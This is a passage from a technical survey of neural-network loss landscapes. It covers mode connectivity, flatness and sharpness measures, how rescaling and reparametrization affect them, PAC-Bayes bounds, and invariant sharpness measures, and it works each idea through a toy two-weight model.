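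The two-weight model helps show why large networks might have this property. Its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of ab = 1, and any path between them has to cross a = 0, where the loss is 1. The minima are therefore disconnected, although Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the minima of linear models like this one form a continuous set. With a second pair of weights, the model computes (ab + cd)x, and a path of zero loss connects the two solutions. As a and b shrink from 1 to 0, c and d can grow from 0 to 1, keeping ab + cd at 1. Then a and b can go from 0 to −1 while c and d shrink back to 0, again keeping the sum at 1. The loss stays at zero because cd makes up for the drop in ab while a and b change sign.

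A path can have low loss along its length and still be narrow, with the loss rising sharply beside it. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *SAM-on-the-Curve* that the usual method controls the loss only on the path. They instead minimize an estimate of the worst loss within a small distance of each point, as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does for a single network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the standard deviation of the loss along the path from about 0.24 to 0.05. On badly blurred images, networks at the midpoints of the new paths were up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate than networks at the midpoints of ordinary paths.

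If solutions with different predictions lie in one connected low-loss region, knowing that training ended there does not tell us which function it learned. An account of how training selects a solution therefore has to explain differences within the region as well. The curves connecting these solutions don't show why training reaches one rather than another, because an optimizer constructs them after training, between two solutions already found.

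### Reordering the neurons

Some barriers on straight lines between solutions come from the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 300 neurons has 300! possible orders, a number with 615 digits, and nothing in training makes two runs settle on the same one.

In the model (ab + cd)x, the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both compute x, the first through ab and the second through cd. Their midpoint has 0.5 for every weight and computes 0.5x, so the loss there is 0.25. Swapping the pairs in the second solution makes it identical to the first, which removes the barrier between them. Permutation alignment does this for full networks by searching for an order of one network's neurons that matches the other's before blending their weights.

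As Calatrava and colleagues recount, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering hidden units would remove the barriers between independently trained networks, and Ainsworth and colleagues supported this with a method called Git Re-Basin. Rescaling can also create barriers between solutions that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two such solutions, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), has a loss of about 4.1.

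So neither the presence nor the absence of a barrier on the straight line between two networks proves whether they compute the same function. In the model ux₁ + vx₂ with its single training example, every point on the line between the solutions (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5) has zero loss, but the two solutions give different outputs on new inputs.

### Barriers between different strategies

Barriers can be more informative about behaviour if the networks share a starting point. According to Vlaar and Frankle, Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two image classifiers trained from the same pretrained weights, but did find one between two trained from scratch. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that text models trained from the same pretrained weights often do have barriers between them.

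They studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. In the main task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share the same words, but that shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic set HANS consists of pairs designed to expose such failures.

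Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. Lines within either group stayed low on the loss for ordinary validation examples, but lines from one group to the other tended to cross a barrier. They measured a barrier's height as the largest value of

L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − [αL(w₁) + (1 − α)L(w₂)],

which is how far the loss of a blend exceeds the same blend of the two losses. They then took the highest barrier on any part of each line and used it to sort the models into two clusters. Cluster membership predicted HANS accuracy far better than the sharpness of each solution did. The larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, sometimes as a shortcut of its own, and the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. A task about duplicate questions also produced clusters that differed in how they handled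 rearranged words.

All the models began from the same pretrained weights, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to have caused these barriers. Differences in strategy are a more plausible cause, but the clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary validation examples. Models varied within clusters too. Those near the boundary behaved a little more like models on the other side, and blends of two word-overlap models had a lower loss on HANS than either model.

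Juneja and colleagues also followed the duplicate-question models during fine-tuning. Some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but models deep inside either cluster became more firmly part of it. Longer training would therefore not have moved most of the word-overlap models to the better cluster. It may be possible to predict early in training which strategy a model will end up with, but the clusters do not explain why one random seed leads to word overlap and another to sentence structure.

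## How rewriting a network changes its sharpness

Judging flatness from a plot is subjective, so most research on flat minima measures it with a number. The usual measures depend on the weights around a solution, so they can change enormously when the same function is written with different weights.

### Four measures of flatness

Dinh and colleagues examine four measures of how flat a minimum w is. The oldest, from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, is the volume of the largest connected set of weights that contains w and has loss below L(w) + ε everywhere, where ε > 0 is a chosen tolerance. A larger volume means a flatter minimum.

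Another measure is the worst rise in the loss within a distance r of the minimum:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of [L(w + v) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w)).

Keskar and colleagues, who introduced this sharpness measure, used a box instead of a ball. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) gives their full definition, in which each weight wᵢ can move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). The search for the worst point covers either all the weights or only a random subspace.

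The remaining two measures are the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian H. For small r, the worst rise is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue, divided by 1 + L(w). Random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² · tr(H) on average.

### The measures in the two-weight model

For the two-weight model, take the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is half the earlier one and saves some factors of 2. The second derivative is b² for the weight a and a² for the weight b. The mixed derivative is 2ab − 1, which equals 1 wherever ab = 1. At a minimum the Hessian is therefore

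[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ].

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0, along the curve of minima, and a² + b². Its trace and largest eigenvalue therefore both equal the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

The largest rise in loss behaves the same way. At (10, 0.1), a step of length 0.1 can move b to 0, where the model outputs zero, or to 0.2, where it outputs twice the right answer. The loss is 0.5 in both cases. From (1, 1), no step of that length raises the loss above about 0.011.

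With ε = 0.005, the low-loss region around both points is the strip between the curves ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1, and its volume (here an area) is infinite. The strip narrows as a grows, but the part from a = 1 to a = 10 has an area of 0.2 · ln 10, or about 0.46, and every further tenfold stretch, such as a = 10 to a = 100, has the same area.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume with loss below 0.005 | infinite | infinite |
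| Worst rise within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |

### The same argument for ReLU networks

Dinh and colleagues prove that ReLU networks behave like this too. Their basic case is a network without biases that has one hidden layer, with n₁ weights before it and n₂ after it. The rescaling symmetry multiplies the weights before the hidden layer by α > 0 and divides those after it by α.

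Their theorem on volume starts from a small box of weights around the minimum, chosen so that the loss stays within the tolerance. Rescaling turns the box into another region with exactly the same functions and losses, and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes this volume arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but rescaling can produce infinitely many copies of the box that don't overlap. Varying α continuously connects all the copies, so they belong to one low-loss region of infinite volume. This holds for every minimum at which neither layer is entirely zero, so the measure can't rank these minima.

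The Hessian changes in a simple way. Since rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, differentiating twice gives

H_new = D H D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by α², and mixed ones stay the same.

Rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has a positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, setting α = 0.01 changes that entry to 10,000γ. The largest eigenvalue is then at least 10,000γ, because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than a diagonal entry. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, a large α has the same effect. The trace grows too, because no eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so the trace is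 at least as large as the largest eigenvalue.

Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can make a valley steep in many directions, not just a few that might still let one call it wide. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, some rescaling pushes at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value. With 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues and a smallest layer of 500 weights, rescaling can make at least 9,500 directions steep. Biases can reduce the number of eigenvalues that rescaling controls in deep networks.

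To put a lower bound on the worst rise in loss within radius r, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length equals r. The ball of radius r around the new weights then contains a point where the whole first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst rise is therefore at least the increase in loss from replacing the trained network with that constant output. The same argument works for Keskar's box when the search covers all the weights, but Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the random-subspace version.

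### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling moves the network to a different point in the same weight space. A more general operation replaces the weights w with new coordinates u, where w = g(u). The network can still compute the same functions, but the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g.

For a single weight w, rewriting the loss in terms of a new variable u multiplies the curvature at a minimum by the square of dw/du. Suppose a loss has minima at w = 1 and w = 8, both with curvature 1, and we set w = u³. The minima are now at u = 1 and u = 2, where dw/du is 3 and 12. Their curvatures become 9 and 144, so one is sixteen times as sharp as the other, even though the network still computes the same function at each minimum. Dinh and colleagues also construct coordinate changes that act only inside a ball around one minimum, which can change the sharpness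 ranking of any finite set of minima.

Weight normalization is a coordinate change used routinely in practice. It writes a group of weights as w = s · v/‖v‖, with a separate length s and direction v. Multiplying v by a positive number c does not change w, but it divides the curvatures with respect to v by c². Choosing c can therefore make any minimum as flat or as sharp in v as one likes. The random-subspace measure fails here too, because a large enough c makes it arbitrarily small.

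### What the theorems leave open

Networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness under these measures. Any solution that generalizes well can be rewritten as a sharp one that computes the same function and generalizes equally well, so a minimum doesn't have to be flat to generalize well.

The theorems about ordinary weights do not show the reverse, that a bad solution has copies as flat as one likes. If the second derivatives on the diagonal add up to T₁ for the first layer and T₂ for the second, the trace after rescaling is

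T₁/α² + α²T₂,

which never falls below 2√(T₁T₂). In the two-weight model this floor is 2. Someone with a good solution of trace 5 and a bad one of trace 50 can always rescale the good one to 500, but may be unable to bring the bad one below 5. Only a change of coordinates, such as weight normalization, removes the floor.

Flatness could therefore still correlate with good generalization among the weights that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had observed such a correlation. A few artificial counterexamples can't refute a statistical pattern, but they show that the pattern needs an explanation beyond flatness.

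### Training happens in one set of coordinates

The most natural defence of flatness is that people don't normally train a network and then multiply one layer by a thousand. Training runs in one fixed set of coordinates, and it may avoid the rescaled versions of a network that compute the same function but have very different sharpness.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that, without weight decay, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) keeps the differences between the squared sizes of a ReLU network's layers constant. If all layers start small, they therefore end up with nearly equal squared sizes. For finite steps that shrink over time, they proved a similar balancing result on a simpler problem, factorizing a low-rank matrix.

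In the two-weight model, the constant is C = a² − b². At a minimum ab = 1, so the trace is

a² + b² = √(C² + 4).

Training from (0.1, 0.2) gives C = −0.03 and a final trace of 2.0002, while training from (10, 0) gives C = 100 and a final trace of 100.02. Small starting values lead to the flat part of the curve. But every run learns f(x) = x, so differences in sharpness between runs reflect only where each run started.

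Experiments with real networks also suggest that training avoids extreme rescalings. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) rescaled the weights of image classifiers and then trained them further. The sharpness jumped but soon returned to a typical value. Gradient flow would preserve the difference in layer sizes, so the finite steps and noise of real training probably contribute to this recovery.

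This defence works best when the networks were trained with the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between flatness and generalization was much weaker with some variants of SGD, including Adam, even without artificial rescaling. If two networks differ in optimizer, starting weights or design, that may be why they differ in sharpness.

### Reading sharpness together with weight size

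PAC-Bayes bounds offer a more theoretical defence. They give an upper limit on the test loss of a network with random noise in its weights. Before seeing the data, we fix a distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, we pick a distribution Q around the trained weights. The bound includes a penalty for the KL divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

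Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, give a simple version. P is a normal distribution around zero with variance σ² for each weight, and Q has the same variance but is centred on the trained weights w. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average test loss with noise ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√([‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)] / m).

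Expected sharpness is the average amount by which the noise raises the training loss. More noise increases expected sharpness but reduces the penalty on the size of the weights. So a flat minimum gives a good guarantee only if its weights are also small relative to the noise scale σ.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether expected sharpness and weight size together track generalization better than sharpness alone. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but more random labels led to higher test error. Worst-case sharpness tracked test error poorly. The pair did better, since at equal expected sharpness the networks with higher test error had larger weights. But the pair did not explain why, on MNIST, wider networks kept generalizing better beyond 128 hidden units,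 because it stopped improving at that width.

Adding a penalty for weight size to the expected sharpness does not solve the problem of rewriting in the two-weight model. The expected sharpness at a minimum is ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴, and the penalty term is (a² + b²)/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the expected sharpness from about 0.01 to 0.5 and the penalty term from 100 to about 5,000. The squared error here can exceed 1, so the bound does not strictly apply, but the two terms still show the effect. In larger networks, some rescalings lower the trace while raising the weight size, but both increase once a rescaling goes far enough in either direction.

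A higher bound at (10, 0.1) is partly justified, because the bound applies to the noisy network and the same noise does more damage there. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove this difference by rescaling the noise along with the weights in a network with a single ReLU neuron. The noisy networks then compute exactly the same functions with the same probabilities, but the KL divergence still grows without limit as the rescaling factor grows.

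The reason is that rewriting the trained network changes Q but not the prior, P. KL divergence stays the same if both go through the same change of coordinates. Dinh and colleagues suspected that this explains how the original argument for flat minima went wrong. Hinton and van Camp's description length uses a KL divergence, whereas a flatness measure leaves out the prior.

Rouchouse and colleagues propose using the rescaling that gives the smallest KL divergence. This is valid because rescaling does not change the functions. They prove that, with a standard normal prior, there is a single best rescaling and that a simple algorithm finds it by adjusting one neuron at a time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to about 5.2 million weights, this typically cut the divergence by three quarters and the bound by half. Some bounds fell from above 1, where they guarantee nothing about the error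 rate, to below 1.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) applies the pairing to transformers that learn functions of T bits. Each target function is a sum of ω parity checks, and each check depends on whether an even number of D particular bits are on. Lintilhac and Shaikh design weights by hand to compute the target, and show that the Hessian trace of this design grows no faster than ωD³. They then assume that training finds a solution that fits the data perfectly and has both a smaller weight size and a smaller average trace under noise than their design. Under this assumption, a PAC-Bayes bound for the design also covers the trained network.

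Their experiments support the assumption, since trained networks scored roughly a hundred times lower on both measures. But it remains an assumption, because training that penalizes a weighted sum of the two could reduce one while increasing the other. The strength of the guarantee also depends heavily on how they compute it. For ten checks on two bits each, with 20 input bits, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if they measure part of the effect of noise on their design. If they derive everything mathematically, the bound needs about 2 billion examples, although only about a million different 20-bit inputs exist.

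Lintilhac and Shaikh argue that sharpness and weight size together are more robust to rescaling than sharpness alone, because simple rescalings often improve one and worsen the other. This argument has limits, since they also prove that rewriting a network they designed can lower both.

Complexity measures other than weight size may work better alongside sharpness. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of trained networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalization gap. They measured sharpness with a Hessian trace that adjusts for the size of each weight. When they used weight size to measure complexity, the network lower on both measures had the larger gap in only 3.5% of pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD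 on CIFAR-10. When they pooled networks of four designs, this rose to 65.6%, which is worse than guessing.

Replacing weight size with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs cut the failures in the pooled networks to 4.1%. Output size depends only on the function the network computes, so rewriting the network can't change it. But for one wide network design without batch normalization, about 28% to 32% of predictions failed with every version of sharpness combined with output size.

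### Transforming the metric as well

Curvature measures how fast the loss rises per unit of distance, so another approach, from geometry, is to change how distance is measured along with the loss when the coordinates change. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, make the measure of distance explicit as a matrix G, called a metric, which gives the squared length of a small step v as vᵀGv. Ordinary distance uses the identity matrix, G = I, which people usually leave out of their formulas.

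They measure curvature with the matrix E = G⁻¹H instead of H. If J is again the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new coordinates, the Hessian at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ and the metric becomes JᵀGJ. Therefore

E_new = (JᵀGJ)⁻¹ JᵀHJ = J⁻¹EJ.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as E. In the example w = u³, the curvatures and the metrics both become 9 and 144, so each ratio remains 1.

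That answers the objection about changing coordinates, as long as everyone transforms the metric too, but it doesn't answer the one about rescaling. Rescaling (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives a different point in the same coordinates. With G = I at both points, the traces are still 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues make this distinction and leave symmetries for future work.

Their result holds for any metric, so it doesn't determine which one to use. If we choose the diagonal metric with entries 1/a² and 1/b² in the two-weight model, the trace of E is 2a²b², which equals 2 at every minimum. Some sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling use this idea. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest taking the metric from the optimizer, with G = I for gradient descent and a metric built from past gradients for Adam. By this measure, Adam finds much sharper minima than SGD. This conclusion no longer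 depends on the coordinates, but it does depend on using a different metric for each optimizer.

*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) argues that curvature should not be invariant. It says Dinh and colleagues were wrong to compare curvatures from two parameter spaces as if they were on the same scale, because each curvature belongs to its own space. This rule is reasonable for coordinate changes, but it gives no reason to disregard the difference between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which lie in the same space.

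## Sharpness measures built to ignore rewriting

Researchers have proposed many sharpness measures designed to give the same value for different weights that compute the same function, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight model. Each measure is unaffected by some rewritings, but most still change under others.

### Moving each weight in proportion to its size

Adaptive sharpness measures the worst rise in loss when every weight can move only by a fraction of its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as

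max over ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w),

where T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values |wᵢ|. In the two-weight model, a move takes (a, b) to (a(1 + s), b(1 + t)) with s² + t² ≤ ρ². Since ab = 1 at a minimum, the product becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), and a and b drop out. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² and ρ = 0.1, the worst rise is 0.0107 at both points. At (10, 0.1) the search region is a long ellipse, in which a can move by up to 1 but b by only 0.01.

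Kwon and colleagues proved that this works for any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. In practice they add a small constant to each |wᵢ|, because otherwise a weight of zero could never move. With a constant of 0.01, the two values become 0.0109 and 0.0119, so rescaling again changes the measure slightly. Keskar's older box measure adds 1, which is large next to most weights, so rescaling still changes it a lot.

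Rotations also change adaptive sharpness. In the model (ab + cd)x, the output depends on the inner product of (a, c) and (b, d), so rotating both pairs by the same angle doesn't change the function. Starting from a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, a 45° rotation makes all four weights about 0.707 and halves the adaptive sharpness, from 0.0107 to 0.0053.

### Combining curvature with weight size

Another repair multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) compute ‖w‖² · tr(H) for each layer, where H contains only that layer's second derivatives. Multiplying the layer by c multiplies ‖w‖² by c² and divides the trace by c², so their product stays the same. In the two-weight model, the measure for the first layer is a² · b², which is 1 at every minimum.

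This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling single neurons. The later version, relative flatness, handles most of those too. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, split a network into the layers that turn an input x into features φ(x), a weight matrix w that multiplies the features, and the rest. Relative flatness is

κ = sum over all pairs of rows s, s′ of ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · tr(H_s,s′),

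where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives that involve one weight from row s and one from row s′.

The formula relies on the identity w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ, which holds for any matrix A, so changing the features in proportion to themselves has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to themselves. A small κ therefore means that the loss barely rises when the features change a little. This applies to unseen data only if new examples have features close to those of training examples and the same labels, and Petzka and colleagues state both conditions.

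One kind of rescaling still changes κ, that of the neurons that produce the features. In (ab + cd)x, let b and d be the chosen layer. Then κ = (b² + d²)(a² + c²), which is 1 when all four weights are 0.707. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 raises κ to 25.5. Petzka and colleagues prove that dividing each feature by its spread over the training data, and adjusting the weights to match, removes this effect too.

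Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, keep only the proportions between a layer's curvatures. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives shares r₁, …, rₙ, and compute

−log(r₁^α + … + rₙ^α) / (1 − α),

usually with α = 0.5 or 1.5. More uneven curvatures give a higher value. With α = 1.5, curvatures of 8, 1 and 1 give −0.50, and three equal ones give −1.10. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same number and leaves the shares alone. Rescaling single neurons changes them, as do nonlinear changes of coordinates. The measure also discards the overall level of curvature, so 8, 1 and 1 count as no sharper than 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001, even if the two layers belong to networks that compute different functions.

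### Measuring distance by the change in predictions

The measures described so far still depend on the coordinates. Suppose a network with one weight has minima at w = 1 and w = 8, both with curvature 1. Multiplying the squared weight by the curvature gives 1 at the first minimum and 64 at the second. If we record the weight as u = w − 5, perhaps because 5 was its value before fine-tuning, the same formula gives 16 and 9, which reverses their order.

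To keep rewriting from affecting sharpness, researchers measure how far the network's predictions move instead of how far its weights do. If the network outputs probabilities, they can do this with the Fisher information matrix F. For a small change v in the weights, ½vᵀFv approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.

A measure that uses F can still depend on the coordinates. The Fisher–Rao norm, wᵀFw, does so because it multiplies F by the weights. If we treat the output of the two-weight model as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the norm is 4a²b², which equals 4 at every minimum. But in the example with u = w − 5, if F is 1 at both minima, the norm is 1 and 64 in w, and 16 and 9 in u. In *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear changes of coordinates can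 alter both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness by large factors.

Their own measure, information geometric sharpness, is

(1/N) · sum over training examples i of gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, which inverts it in the directions where it is not zero. A change of coordinates alters the gradients and F in ways that cancel exactly. Jang and colleagues also prove that the value stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the function, which covers every rescaling.

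This measure is the most complete repair, but it discards a lot. With squared error, every gᵢ is zero at a perfect fit, so the measure is zero at every perfect fit of any model, including every minimum of the two-weight model. Classifiers have a similar problem. If a two-class network's N gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, the formula reduces to the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the right label of example i. The measure then depends only on the network's confidence on the training data.

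*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher matrix. This is the trace of Kristiadi and colleagues' matrix E with G as the metric, so it does not depend on the coordinates. In the two-weight model, G has no inverse at a minimum because moving along the curve ab = 1 does not change any output. With the pseudo-inverse instead, the measure is 1 at every minimum.

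For real networks, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonals of G and H and add a constant to the entries of G to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. In the two-weight model, the diagonal version is 2 at both points without the constant, but 1.98 and 1.50 with a constant of 0.01. They report that rescaling changed their estimate, though much less than it changed the ordinary trace. They attribute this change to the diagonal approximation, but rescaling multiplies matching diagonal entries of G and H by the same factor, so the added constant or sampling noise is a more likely cause.

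The experiments provide little evidence on whether the correction helps. On MNIST, the estimate was about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace at all three batch sizes and with Adam, so the two measures ranked those networks identically. The paper's bound on the generalization gap has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

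### Treating equivalent weights as one point

Transformers have more symmetries than ReLU networks. An attention layer scores pairs of words by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by the matching inverse leaves every score unchanged. If these vectors have 64 entries, the matrix has 4,096 free numbers, whereas rescaling each entry separately involves only 64.

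da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that this is why older measures fail on transformers. They treat all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point, which gives a new curved space called a quotient. Geodesic sharpness is the worst loss within a given distance in that space, measured along its shortest paths. Computing those paths exactly is too hard, so they approximate them. The simplest approximation gives back adaptive sharpness, and they found that they needed the higher-order terms to recover a link with test performance.

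*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats networks with one hidden layer in the same way, merging copies that differ only in the order or scale of their neurons. A quotient removes only the symmetries its designers included, so any they miss can still change the result.

| Measure | Value at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | Rewriting it removes | Rewriting that can still change it |
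|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0107 | Rescaling | Rotations, new coordinates |
| Relative flatness | 1 | Rescaling of layers and most neurons | Rescaling of the feature neurons, new coordinates |
| Rényi sharpness | 0 | Rescaling of layers | Rescaling of neurons, new coordinates |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | Rescaling | New coordinates |
| Information geometric sharpness | 0 | All smooth rewriting | None, if computed exactly |
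| tr(G⁻¹H) | 1 | All smooth rewriting | None, if computed exactly |
| Geodesic sharpness | Equal by design | Symmetries in the quotient | Symmetries left out of it |

### A shift that changes no prediction

A measure can be invariant in theory even when the version people compute is not. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this problem in a common proxy for relative flatness.

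The last layer of a classifier has a matrix W with one row of weights per class. Multiplying W by the features h gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same vector v to every row raises every score by v · h. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change.

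Exact relative flatness for this layer doesn't change either. But recent work replaces it with an upper bound that is easier to compute,

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²),

where p is the list of predicted probabilities. The shift changes ‖W‖², so a large enough v makes B as large as one likes.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and one feature, equal to 1, with weights 0 for class 0 and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for class 1. It gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. B is 0.21, and the exact value is 0.107. Adding 10 to both weights raises B to 95 but doesn't change the exact value or the probabilities.

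This can matter even when nobody adds 10. Statisticians often set the row of one reference class to zero. Opazo proved that this convention doubles B, on average over the choice of reference class, compared with centred rows, which average to zero. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using each of the ten classes in turn as the reference multiplied B by 1.94 to 2.05. Without such a convention, B started only 10% to 12% above its value for centred rows, and weight decay reduced the excess during training.

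### A robustness guarantee that fails

Opazo reports that Walter and colleagues used B to build a robustness certificate, a guarantee that the loss on an example will rise by no more than a set amount if its input changes by less than a given distance. Their formula bounds the rise with a curvature term and a small cubic term. They leave out the slope on the grounds that it is zero at a minimum.

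At a minimum of the average loss, though, only the slope of that average has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with input 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which it does with weights 0 and log 2. Increasing the difference between the two weights changes the loss on each example with label 1 at a rate of −1/3, and on the example with label 0 at a rate of 2/3. These three rates add up to zero, so the average loss has zero slope even though none of the individual losses does.

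Now change the input of an example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises from log(1 + 2⁻¹) to log(1 + 2^−0.99), an increase of 0.00232. The certificate's formula allows

(0.01² / (2 · 0.99²)) · B + 2 · 0.01³ / (24 · 0.99³) ≈ 0.000011,

so the true rise is more than 210 times the supposed maximum. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certificate would declare any change of up to 0.0299 safe, yet a change of 0.01 already exceeds the tolerance 23 times over.

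The bound fails here because the slope term is missing, not because of the row shift. Centring the rows would halve B and make the violation about twice as bad. Adding 10 to both weights would raise the bound to 0.0049 and make it hold without changing the classifier.

Opazo's repair restores the slope and replaces B with D, the largest distance between any two rows of W, which a shift cannot change. If the features change by a distance d, the loss rises by at most

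d · ‖g‖ + D²d²/8,

where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its features. In the counterexample this gives 0.002317, just above the true rise of 0.002316.

The omission matters in trained networks too. In each of five ResNets, Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that increased the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term allowed. The repaired bound always held, but it became loose for larger moves, with a median of 38 times the true rise at 1%. It also covers only changes to features, so a guarantee for input images needs a separate limit on how fast the features can change with the input.

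### Equal classifiers, different training steps

Using B as a training term, as Han and colleagues did in a study of grokking, raises a different problem. If B described the function a network computes, training on it should have the same effect on two networks that compute the same function.

Opazo tested this on 45 trained models: ten transformers for modular addition, ten for modular multiplication, ten small networks for subtraction, ten classifiers on fixed image features and five complete ResNets. Each model had one copy with centred rows and another with rows shifted until B was 100 times larger. The two copies' predictions matched to within 10⁻¹⁰, and each copy took one training step on the same data with the same optimizer state.

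After one training step that included B, the two copies in each of the 45 pairs differed. Copies of the subtraction networks disagreed on 15% to 21% of their predictions. For the five ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. B is the product of ‖W‖² and a factor that depends on the predictions, so the training term pushes harder on the predictions when ‖W‖² is larger. Weakening the term for the shifted copy doesn't generally fix this, because it also weakens the part of the push that the shift had not changed.

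Row centring fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing ‖W‖². This gives the smallest B that any shift can reach, which is still a valid upper bound on relative flatness. After centring, the copies in each pair had the same value almost to numerical precision. But the centred bound was still more than 100 times the exact relative flatness in the modular addition models, and centring removes only this one symmetry. The factor of 100 in the tests was deliberate, and ordinary training left the image classifiers much closer to centred.

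### Invariant measures can still miss the difference

Zhang, Sun and Liu consider invariance necessary but not sufficient for a measure to track generalization. A formula that returned the same number for every network would be invariant, but it couldn't distinguish networks that generalize well from those that don't.

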